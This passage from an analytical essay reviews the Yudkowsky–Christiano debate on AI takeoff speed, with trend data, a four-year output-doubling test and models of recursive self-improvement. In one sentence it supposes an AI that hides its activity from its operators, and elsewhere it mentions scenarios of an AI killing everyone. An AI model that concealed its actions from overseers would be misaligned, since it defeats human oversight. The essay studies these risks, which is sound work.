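The rise from Crazy Stone's 1,900 points to AlphaGo Fan's 3,144 took a little over three years, when at the old rate it would have taken about six. Some of the difference came from hardware, since extra processors alone could lift the first AlphaGo from around 2,200 points to well over 3,000. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that, as in chess, exponential growth in hardware brought only roughly linear gains in Elo, or less. AlphaGo Fan was therefore at most a few years ahead of the trend when it beat Fan Hui. Most of the excess came over the next two years, when ratings rose by about 1,000 points a year. Yet the Fan Hui match shocked Yudkowsky most. In January 2016 he called it a sign that little time might remain, and a break of at least a decade with the trend. AlphaGo Zero surprised him less. Crossing the human level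 seems to have impressed people more than the larger gains beyond it.

Forecasts made before the match were also mixed. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had thought a computer victory was another ten years away. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was only a year too early. Progress then slowed, so he might well have predicted a later date if he had extended the trend again in 2014.

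Christiano attributed the jump to investment. Go had attracted very little effort before DeepMind arrived, and Zen was mostly the work of one programmer. DeepMind assigned fifteen to twenty people to AlphaGo and gave them far more computing power than any earlier Go project had reported. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, mainly because researchers used more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Christiano argued that progress can jump by several years when a large laboratory takes over from a lone programmer. He expected AI that can do AI research to come from an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars, so nobody could produce a similar jump by greatly increasing investment.

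Chess offers a check on the investment theory, because programmers had worked on it steadily for decades. Christiano pointed to a long-running list of chess-program ratings and asked whether neural networks had caused a visible jump. Yudkowsky guessed that the curve would steepen a little at Deep Blue, level off and rise again with DeepMind's programs, but he did not remember anyone being surprised. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reported that AlphaZero won 28 games against the leading program, Stockfish, and drew the other 72. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, compared with over 3,000 between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone. The smaller lead in chess is what the investment theory predicts. The evidence is imperfect, because the best chess programs draw so often that even a real advance barely shows in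 the ratings, and DeepMind was aiming for generality more than strength.

The theory has two weaknesses. The first is that Christiano had not published it before AlphaGo, and he said it was "enough of a retrodiction" that he deserved little credit. Yudkowsky complained that people can always find a trend line that leads to whatever happened, though Christiano said the Go graph dated from 2014, so it at least was not drawn in hindsight. The second is that it is unclear how to decide whether a field is crowded. Go was neglected in 2014, but AI as a whole was not. Yudkowsky could imagine a decisive system coming from an obscure part of a rich industry, where one company spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Christiano thought such areas become rare as a technology grows in importance. But he agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero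 did, that ability would grow extremely fast.

### General ability from human text

Neither man had described the kind of system that later came closest to general ability. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is mostly one large network trained to predict text, and is arguably simpler in design than the original AlphaGo. GPT-3 and its successors can translate, write programs and answer questions in many fields without a separate component for each. This counts against Hanson's claim that broad ability needs complex combinations of tools, and his estimate of centuries looks far too long. His sympathetic reader had asked for a record of capability rising without a rise in complexity, and these systems come close to providing one.

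However, some of the complexity has moved from the architecture into the data and engineering. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites the paper on Google's PaLM 2 language model, which credits 18 people for work on the data, more than for the architecture. It also cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred small improvements, the kind of progress Hanson had expected.

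Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 turned out simpler and more general than even he had argued. The comparison's search of the old debate found no clear prediction that simple designs would generalise widely. Yudkowsky had predicted that a few deep insights would matter more than hardware, and that the right architecture could do without most of what people had accumulated. But language models need enormous computing power and learn from a large share of everything people have written. Developers then often improve them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The original AlphaGo also learned by imitation first and practice afterwards, whereas AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation.

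The assumption that Yudkowsky asked his critics to write down in 2017 has therefore turned out to be half wrong. General systems did need human knowledge, but a single network could absorb vast amounts of it in months of training. Hanson was right that this knowledge mattered, but if he expected it to keep AI divided into narrow specialities, he was wrong. The knowledge also didn't give one project a lasting lead, because most of the text was available to any company that could afford the computers, and within a few years several companies had comparable models.

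## Why did Christiano expect AI to transform the economy before superintelligence?

Paul Christiano (2018) argued for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds*, a blog post published on 24 February, four months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. His argument did not depend on Hanson's picture of intelligence as a collection of parts. He accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion and disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about the period before it. As he understood the fast view, weaker systems might have sizeable effects, but these would be tiny compared with those of the first real AGI, and economic growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. Christiano expected weaker AI to change the world radically before the first real AGI, so the most powerful systems would arrive when strange things were already happening and most people were alarmed.

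In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a shorter companion post, Christiano said that many people working on AI safety strongly disagreed with him. He thought they were planning for a world much like 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He said he did not feel he understood their view and had written the post partly to get someone to state it clearly.

### The basic argument

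Christiano's argument has two premises:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. A slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

Christiano argued that a slightly less capable AI would probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that this earlier AI would already transform the world. If both claims are true, the world changes radically before the incredibly intelligent AI exists. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting AI to speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, then radically.

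Christiano expected a slightly worse AI to come first because a worse version of something is usually easier to figure out, and because people would have good reason to build it. He argued that if a project could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by raising half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it. The earlier AI would have brought six months of enormous profits. A rival could also have gained a large military advantage earlier and for less money.

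He described the later stages of this process in a September 2021 chat about the post (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November. Christiano said that at some point AI makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. Doubling the speed again might take another six months, and the next doubling three. If the steps take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, they add up to 24 months. This is also an intelligence explosion, but the early steps last long enough for other people to notice and respond. AI overtakes human researchers when it improves things about as fast as they do, which Christiano estimated would happen when progress doubles roughly once a year. He saw no reason for AI to overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

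Christiano used "twice as good" to describe the field's real output, after accounting for any delays that people cause. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers became the main obstacle, Christiano said his prediction would be wrong in that case. He added that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for research and then one day became willing.

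### Earlier than what?

Under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argues that if two people agree on when superintelligence will arrive, the one who expects a slow takeoff also expects AI to affect the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He pointed out that the two sides disagree on the date, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further in the future.

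Christiano's two premises concern the order of events and leave the dates open. Suppose someone with Yudkowsky's view expects superintelligence in 2030, before AI has changed the world much, while someone with Christiano's view expects AI to begin transforming the economy in 2033 and superintelligence to follow in 2040. In the slow takeoff, AI starts to matter seven years before superintelligence, but three years later than it does in the fast takeoff. Christiano counts back from superintelligence, which makes the slow view sound like the more dramatic one, though comparing calendar dates is also accurate.

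Yudkowsky also rejected the 3,000% figure as a description of his view. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so no one would ever measure a year of extremely high growth.

### The four-year-doubling test

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He chose output because very powerful AI would make it grow much faster. He thought it was also a good guide to AI's other effects, including military ones, although critics have disputed this.

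The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise, every growing economy would pass. If output doubled during 2040, it would also have at least doubled over the four years from 2037 to 2040, because those years include 2040.

At a steady growth rate g, output doubles in n years when (1 + g)^n = 2. Growth of 3% a year doubles it in about 23 years. An eight-year doubling needs about 9% a year, a four-year doubling about 19%, and a one-year doubling 100%. The world economy is still at the bottom of this range. In July 2026 the Australian Industry Group (2026) reported that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected world growth of 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) credited demand for AI with already lifting countries that supply the technology industry, but growth would have to be about six times faster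 for world output to double in four years.

The table follows two imaginary economies that both start at 100 and both double in year 8.

| Year | Growth, path A | Output, path A | Growth, path B | Output, path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 20% | 159 | 4% | 114 |
| 5 | 25% | 199 | 5% | 119 |
| 6 | 30% | 259 | 8% | 129 |
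| 7 | 50% | 389 | 15% | 148 |
| 8 | 100% | 777 | 100% | 296 |

Path A passes the test because output more than doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, a full year before the one-year doubling starts. Christiano expected something close to Path A. He thought AI would make growth of perhaps 50% a year possible before it made 100% possible, probably years earlier. Path B fails because output grows by only 36% in the four years before year 8, although people would certainly notice the growth in year 7, which is five times today's rate.

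*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI can also improve steadily and still produce something like path B. If AI begins as a tiny part of the economy, it can grow very quickly for years without much effect on the total, until shortly before it makes up most of the economy. Suppose the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year and AI's output multiplies by the same factor every year. If AI's output triples each year, world output passes the test with about two months to spare. If it quadruples, the one-year doubling begins about four months before the four-year doubling has finished, and the takeoff counts as fast. Starting with a smaller AI industry delays both doublings equally, so it does not change the result. Neither case involves a jump, so continuous progress is not enough to pass the test. Christiano's prediction also requires AI's share of the economy to grow slowly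 enough, or to have become large early enough.

Economic history mostly supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The cases it found were in prehistory, where estimates of output are little better than guesses. But Yudkowsky's warning about extending past trends applies here too, since no earlier period had machines that could do research.

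Forecasters have leaned towards Christiano's view, but without much confidence. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), a public forecasting question that uses his exact words, stood at 57% in April 2025, lower than the 69% given in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* after the 2021 debate. That question has no early deadline, but WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), on the same site, does. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. Christiano himself told Alexander that he saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

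Yudkowsky was happy to argue that the world would fail the test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within a few days counted as a one-year doubling. For the world to pass, he argued, an AI would have to be general enough to double the world economy, and businesses would have to adopt it everywhere despite regulation. Yet for the whole four years, nobody could find a way to turn it, or anything else, into an AI that ends the world. He thought this was an oddly specific thing to expect. It seems less odd if AI keeps improving throughout, as Christiano supposed, because no single system has to stay at the same level for four years. But the objection still has force if AI improves much faster than companies can put it to use.

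### Does 95% of the design bring 10% of the effect?

Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but he thought this might not matter, because the precursor could arrive only hours earlier or be of no practical use. Fermi's pile, for example, was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

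He objected more strongly to the idea that the slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effect. An AI built on 19 of the 20 insights behind a later system doesn't have to be 95% as intelligent, and even 95% of the design might not produce 10% of the effect. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. He also asked who had published all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and launched a currency a year earlier that handled a tenth as many transactions. He had trouble thinking of a clear case where a design close to a successful one had achieved a proportionate effect, though he could think of many that had achieved almost nothing.

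Even a small difference in ability can matter a lot if it crosses a threshold in the outside world. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity would have reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators might catch it, whereas one that could hide everything could act freely. Other improvements make no difference because something else causes the delay. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes years. Yudkowsky also made separate arguments for a jump, based on self-improvement and the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

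The business examples are weaker than they first appear. Amazon's market value reflects how much of online shopping one company captured. A competitor with nearly the same ideas might be worth very little even while customers were steadily moving online. Yudkowsky conceded something similar when he said that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to a major achievement, even if no near-copy of the eventual winner does. A new design can also remain weak for years. Bitcoin may have had no close predecessor, but it did not transform finance immediately. Alexander describes cryptocurrency in 2010 as small and hard to use, and says it took until 2020 to become the next big thing.

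Christiano made much the same point in 2021 about Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant. He thought that whether a technology caused a sudden change depended on whether its first version could already have a very large effect. He said that people usually build the first version somewhat before the technology can have such an effect, and then improve it. He considered the first Codex almost useless and expected it to improve fairly smoothly with scale and research.

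Christiano's main answer, though, was that people optimise AI for usefulness. A feature that nobody is trying to improve can change suddenly as a by-product of something else. But when many people are trying to improve it, they use each easy improvement as soon as they find it, so few large ones remain. Alexander compares the exception to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. That can happen only if the managers have overlooked something obvious for years, and AI companies are unlikely to overlook ways of making their products more useful.

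In the chat, Christiano said he had no strong view on whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology. He meant that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the decisive one. If an AI could go foom in a day, there would have been another, years earlier, that could do it in a month, and that one would have started the takeoff. This version of the argument does not depend on how much of a design two systems share, so the Amazon and Bitcoin examples do not directly count against it. But it assumes much of what Yudkowsky denies, since someone who thinks the ability to self-improve appears all at once has no reason to believe in the earlier, slower system.

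The argument from usefulness also assumes that developers can tell which research will pay off. Yudkowsky questioned this using an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who holds that innovation depends on "secrets", valuable things that people could find out but most have not. He thought Christiano's argument left no room for such a secret about AGI, because it required everyone with enough money to know the profitable path and be on it already. If investors were that capable, he said, mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19. This overstates what Christiano's argument requires. Progress can be fairly steady if several rich companies are searching for improvements in roughly the right area, even if all of them miss some. But the decisive research does have to lie within that area. Christiano said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if an industry that had spent $100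 billion on research in its whole history spent $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky objected that regulation would keep better houses, aeroplanes and medicines off the market even if AI could help make them. Christiano replied that AI could help people make more of other things, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips. He thought some governments might block this, but that it was unlikely they all would. The changes also would not need to reach every business. He put Google at about 1% of the US economy in 2021, and imagined it and its peers growing to between 10% and 20%.

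### How the argument differs from Hanson's

Yudkowsky placed Christiano's post in the same tradition as Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, and said it would appeal to people whom AlphaGo and GPT-3 had caught off guard. Christiano regarded Hanson as a typical believer in slow takeoff. But when a reader asked in 2018 how their views differed, Christiano said that Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that AI is messy and has many parts, were irrelevant to his own conclusion. He disagreed with many of those claims and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the case.

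Hanson needs those claims because he argues that no single project can improve at everything at once. Christiano's argument would work equally well if intelligence were one simple, general skill, as long as weaker but useful forms of it appeared first. The success of large language models therefore weakens Hanson's case much more than Christiano's, since a single general network fits a slow takeoff if each version is somewhat more useful than the last.

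Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy, but Christiano allowed that the acceleration might happen mostly inside one large firm, as long as it was continuous and the firm's earlier systems had already had large effects.

Yudkowsky made a stronger objection when he complained that Christiano and Hanson treated smooth progress as the default and left their opponents to prove that a jump would occur. He asked how readers would react to an essay that assumed fast takeoff and only showed that each argument for slow takeoff might be wrong. Christiano's default rests on the claim that most technologies improve gradually once people are working hard on them. If that claim were false, he would lose the basis for his default, but Hanson could still argue that ideas leak and firms trade, so no project keeps a breakthrough to itself for long.

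## Do the arguments for a sudden jump in capability hold up?

Christiano treated gradual progress as the default, so he needed to explain why the usual arguments for a jump did not overturn it. *Takeoff speeds* answers each one briefly. Yudkowsky replied to the post section by section in September 2021, and those replies open the transcript of his discussion with Christiano. Christiano thought each argument was compatible with smoothly accelerating growth, so together they did not make fast takeoff more likely. That follows only if each of his answers succeeds, and some are much better than others.

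### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived a few million years ago, but only humans have built cities and nuclear reactors. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this contrast as the evidence people usually give for a discontinuity in AI, and Yudkowsky returned to it repeatedly in 2021.

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky had drawn a narrower conclusion from the fossils, that evolution did not need exponentially more selection for each further gain in intelligence. If each step had required ten times as much selection as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By his dates, the earlier step took 3.2 million years and the later one 1.8 million. He acknowledged that fossil names are arbitrary markers and that the first step might have brought ten times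 as much improvement, but he answered that brain sizes, preserved tools, campfires and throat shapes all seem to change at a steady or mildly accelerating rate. Steeply diminishing returns should also have given other species time to catch up, yet only humans have complex language. By contrast, millions of species are poisonous, and none has left the rest far behind.

Selection on brains may have become more intense once hominids competed mainly through cleverness, and that could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky used a standard result from genetics to limit this possibility. A mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of size N, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With s = 3% and N = 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. With a tenth of that advantage, the chance falls to 0.6%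 and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If successive mutations had helped much less, evolution would have almost stopped. He allowed one exception, since mates who prefer the cleverest partner available can turn a small mental advantage into a large reproductive one.

He also considered whether the evolutionary record is misleading because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study it. If many people each try to open five locks in five hours, and each lock takes far longer than that on average, the few who succeed will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, even if some locks were much harder than others. By the same reasoning, a very improbable step in evolution should take up a large share of Earth's history, and the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to have included one.

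Yudkowsky's argument from hominid brain size is a reasonable case that intelligence did not become steeply harder to improve. It gives less support to a sudden jump, because the curve of brain size is itself fairly smooth. The abrupt change was in the effect hominids had on the world.

He applied the evidence to engineering by imagining that people take eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. This would astonish him, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on the first stage and less than two million on the second. In a footnote he added that if it happened anyway, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like it, much as chess programs beat people by methods that are no use for anything else. Something like this did happen. In 2021 he described GPT-3 as less deeply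 general than a chimpanzee but better at a wide range of tasks involving text. AI has not gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them, so the short distance between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to the distance between one AI system and the next.

Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness. Chimpanzees were under little pressure to make technology, do science or accumulate culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a long time. Evolution does not favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge, and it can start to favour a skill quite abruptly when circumstances change. AI developers want usefulness from the start, so he expected the usefulness of AI to rise more steadily.

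He also put a limit on how much this one case could prove. Suppose intelligence does improve as smoothly as other technologies, but evolution still had a one-in-three chance of producing a leap for the reasons he gave. The human leap is then at most three times as likely under the opposite theory, which would move someone from even odds to 75% confidence in that theory. If the chance was only one in twenty, the leap could be up to twenty times as likely. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few contradictory data points often do not deserve a high prior probability.

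Yudkowsky's main reply was that human evolution shows which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many separate humans from chimpanzees. Yet the mental abilities people evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other were enough for chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concluded that some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up many fields at once, even if no one is looking for it. He accepted that AI might take another route, and that people who aim at generality should expect a somewhat different curve. But he wanted Christiano to say what that curve would be, as he himself had tried to do in 2013, instead of noting a difference and going back to assuming smooth progress.

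In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo split Christiano's answer into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. One of his reasons is that culture can become much more valuable when the ability to copy skills improves only slightly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty, and at 97.5% about forty. Continuous effort to improve copying would not remove this effect.

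A reader replied to Ngo that simple improvements to chimpanzees obviously existed, since humans evolved, and that the question was whether AI researchers would overlook similar ones. Ngo thought they might. Researchers had once dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, and he doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees. People also choose only the goal and training procedure for a modern AI, and training then shapes the system in ways they barely understand. If they can measure only a rough substitute for the ability they want, training may miss it for the same reason evolution did.

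Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explained the human leap differently. When animals die, almost everything they learned is lost, and they pass on little besides their genes. Human culture preserved part of what each generation had learned. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in the twenty years evolution takes to make one. Even if culture kept only a ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would move about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and each new model uses so much more than the last that reusing all the earlier training would give a much smaller speedup.

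Pope's explanation removes the main reason to expect a leap as large as the human one, but other reasons to expect a leap remain. The human case still shows that a small change can have very wide effects when it allows gains to accumulate, and Christiano's answer does not rule that out. But the human case gives little information about how long weaker, useful AI systems would exist before a leap, because nobody was trying to make chimpanzees useful. Pope thought that AIs could still cause a fast takeoff by doing AI research or collecting their own training data, although he expected it to be less abrupt than the one culture had produced.

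### A missing insight

Another argument for a jump is that AI lacks one or more crucial ideas, and that whoever finds the last one will go straight from a weak system to a very powerful one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an insight that turns a mere pattern matcher directly into a true intelligence. Christiano replied that such discoveries are uncommon in the history of technology, and asked for the best examples of them. He added that past successes in AI had owed relatively little to such discoveries.

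Yudkowsky named several examples, including fission weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel and their attention to stability, AlphaGo, and AlphaFold 2, which shocked protein-folding specialists by combining many existing ideas. He also named the transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-3. This is the most relevant example because it came from the field that later produced general systems. Christiano said the transformer had helped significantly with the tasks of the time, but the gain was not huge compared with those from larger models and other improvements. He admitted that he had only one good graph in mind. Yudkowsky replied that a decisive idea might make little difference to popular tests at first, then improve much faster than older methods on tasks few people were measuring.

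Yudkowsky and Christiano nearly agreed about individual projects. Yudkowsky compared the missing insight to batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network within a workable range. Some systems hardly learn without it. Christiano expected such sudden successes all the time in individual projects, but seldom in the world's best system, because its builders have already made the easy improvements.

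The size of a jump can also depend on when an insight arrives. Ngo pointed out that some insights replace computing power, so that steady growth in hardware smooths over the gaps between them, while others make computing power more valuable. Suppose the number of steps in a calculation on n items grows with n², and someone finds a method whose steps grow only with n log n. The new method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million, so the jump is bigger if computers are already handling large problems when the method is found. Ngo tentatively guessed that AI had moved towards the second kind of insight. When a reader put a similar argument to Christiano in 2018, he said he knew of no example with a large economic effect. He said he would be more sympathetic to fast takeoff if it had ever happened, and would probably change his view a lot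 if it were common.

The argument from a missing insight is weak on its own, because nobody in 2018 or 2021 could say what the insight was or why weaker versions of it would be useless. Christiano could cite a better record for improvements at the centre of the field, but his reasoning is less reassuring about ideas from its edges, where few people are looking. He also answered the suggestion that AGI might appear as a by-product of other work, but Yudkowsky had never believed this and expected AGI to come from a project that set out to build it.

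### Universality and understanding

A system is universal, in Christiano's sense, if it could keep learning by itself, given enough time, until it reached any level of ability. A small improvement in design might have an enormous effect if it moved a system just past this threshold, because the system could then eventually learn whatever it was missing instead of getting stuck.

Christiano replied that the first AI systems to cross this threshold would be slow and weak, rather than already having every other ability in place. If universality is so valuable, he argued, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it as soon as they can. He thought that people could already build a universal system in 2018, but had no reason to because it would perform so badly.

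Yudkowsky found the first part very plausible, and expected AGI to arrive long before anyone built something as complicated as a chimpanzee. But he argued that a system that is weak when it becomes universal need not stay weak for long. The project might give it a hundred times more computing power within a year. It might also begin with advantages that early humans lacked, such as exact arithmetic, very fast thought, access to its own code and the ability to master a game by practising against itself for a day. He thought Christiano was right about the moment when a system becomes universal, but had skipped the steps from there to a four-year doubling of the economy. That criticism is fair. If a system becomes universal early, while it is still weak, there is no jump at that threshold, but this doesn't settle how fast the system improves afterwards.

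Christiano also discussed the argument that understanding "clicks". On this view, facts about the world are so closely connected that a system might pass quickly from understanding little to understanding nearly everything. He wrote that he did not yet understand the argument and was unsure whether it had any merit. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had described the wrong idea. The actual argument, he said, was that training on one set of problems can produce a general ability that also works on very different ones. Many things seemed to him to have clicked at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, although he still considered most of what such models learned to be shallow.

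A sudden jump in one skill doesn't imply a sudden jump in overall capability. Suppose an AI has to learn a hundred equally important skills and masters each one overnight. If those nights are scattered over ten years, its total ability rises by 1% of its final level about every five weeks, which looks smooth over the decade. The total jumps only if many skills depend on the same missing piece. The argument for a sudden jump therefore requires evidence of such a piece, and the main evidence Yudkowsky offered was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

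### Mediocre before great

Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump in 2008 centred on recursive self-improvement. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that even simple models of self-improvement do not behave so smoothly, and pointed to the "very huge gap" between k = 0.999 and k = 1.001, where k is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

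The gap does appear, but only after many rounds. The table shows the total number of improvements after different numbers of rounds, starting from one.

| Rounds | Total at k = 0.999 | Total at k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

After a hundred rounds the two systems are almost indistinguishable, but after ten thousand one has stopped and the other is growing without limit. The first thousand rounds last almost three years if each takes a day, while all ten thousand are over in less than three hours if each takes a second. A tiny difference in k can decide whether growth continues but, as with Fermi's pile, the speed depends on the length of a round. In 2022 Christiano wrote that he expected k to be above 1 well before takeoff, while progress was still slow by human standards.

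Nobody knew how capable an AI would have to be to set off an intelligence explosion. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky placed the threshold somewhere between a better version of existing programs that optimised other programs and an AI equal to John von Neumann that could think faster and along many lines at once. He thought it might well lie below human ability in most respects. Natural selection had produced humans without foresight by trying perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms, and an AI that was a poor computer scientist might likewise compensate by trying far more ideas than people could. Since new AI programs kept entering untested territory without setting off an explosion, he gave any particular one much less than a 50% chance of doing so.

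Yudkowsky used human history to estimate how long the mediocre stage would last. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is very little time for evolution. He translated this into a month, or possibly an hour, for AI to go from mediocre to great at self-improvement, and he thought it mattered little which.

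Christiano drew the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that culture overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, not when culture had become infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history that had been. By Pope's figures, people make 1.2 billion updates in a lifetime for each step of evolution. Culture would then match evolution when it preserved about a billionth of what people learned, and would be 100,000 times faster once it preserved a ten-thousandth. If that fraction rose slowly, the crossover was gradual. Stone hand axes changed little for more than a million years, so early culture was probably slow, which favours Christiano's view.

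### When does AI overtake human researchers?

Christiano likewise put the crossover in AI research at the point where AI contributes as much as human researchers, so that the field moves twice as fast as it would without AI.

If AI's contribution to research doubles every year, it speeds research up by 12.5% three years before it matches the human contribution, 25% two years before and 50% one year before, so people would have years of warning. If it doubles every day, it is less than a thousandth of the human contribution ten days before matching it, and nobody would notice it.

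After the crossover, AI does most of the research, and each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. In Christiano's example, successive doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months.

| Months elapsed | Research speed | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| 12 | 2 | 6 months |
| 18 | 4 | 3 months |
| 21 | 8 | 6 weeks |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3 weeks |

By the tenth doubling, research is about a thousand times faster than at the start, and only seventeen hours of the 24 months remain. Physical limits would slow this down before then, but even Christiano's slow takeoff ends as abruptly as anything Yudkowsky described in 2008, and the two disagree about what comes before that ending.

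If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, the total time is T/(1 − q) when q is below 1. With T = 12 months, the total is 24 months if q is 0.5, just over 13 months if q is 0.1, and ten years if q is 0.9. If q is 1 or more, the total is infinite and the process never runs away. Speeding up the later doublings can't bring the total below the length of the first, so a takeoff lasting days needs a first doubling that lasts days at most. With T = 1 day and q = 0.5, for example, the total is two days.

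Christiano thought a first doubling of this length unlikely because people do most of the work of improving AI until the crossover. He therefore expected AI's ability to do research to improve over years, roughly as fast as people could improve it. Such a doubling could still happen if human researchers suddenly improved AI much faster than before, for instance by finding a missing insight. It could also happen if AI were already capable of much more research than it was doing, but something was holding it back.

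Research could speed up suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people could do. Suppose that research consists of ten steps in sequence, each of which takes a person one day, and that AI is a thousand times faster at any step it can manage. When AI can do nine steps, the last one still takes a day, so research is only about ten times faster than with people alone. When AI learns the tenth, research becomes a thousand times faster than with people alone, so automating that one step speeds it up about a hundredfold. Christiano expected that by the time the last person was removed from a process, people would be making only modest improvements. That is plausible if AI can do a poor version of the tenth step earlier and developers can organise the work around it. Yudkowsky said the question had little to do with his view, but he doubted that Christiano's answer described how cars had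 replaced horses or how programs had replaced people at Go.

Another obstacle might be that nobody has tried to use the system for research. In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined a powerful prototype that its owners had not used to automate AI research, because earlier versions were no good at it or large companies had been slow to adopt them. In one of his scenarios, an AI inside DeepMind helps a little with other experiments until someone sets its successor to work on its own design, and the results persuade the laboratory to give it ten times the computing power. Christiano had already allowed for this exception, but he doubted that profit-seeking companies would leave such a useful system idle. Yudkowsky thought that companies often overlook what they have.

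Yudkowsky also questioned whether anyone could say that AI was "roughly as fast as the humans", because he did not know what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how the quality of results changes at a fixed level of spending. Both measures are workable, but Yudkowsky was not convinced that they captured anything important.

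A single training run can turn a useless system into an excellent one in days, as AlphaGo Zero's did, but this adds little to the other arguments for a sudden jump. Christiano replied that the right comparison is with the best system anyone could have trained six months earlier. Yudkowsky answered that the earlier system might fall just short of a threshold. That answer relies on there being a threshold, so the argument from fast training also depends on one of the others.

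### How far has AI sped up AI research?

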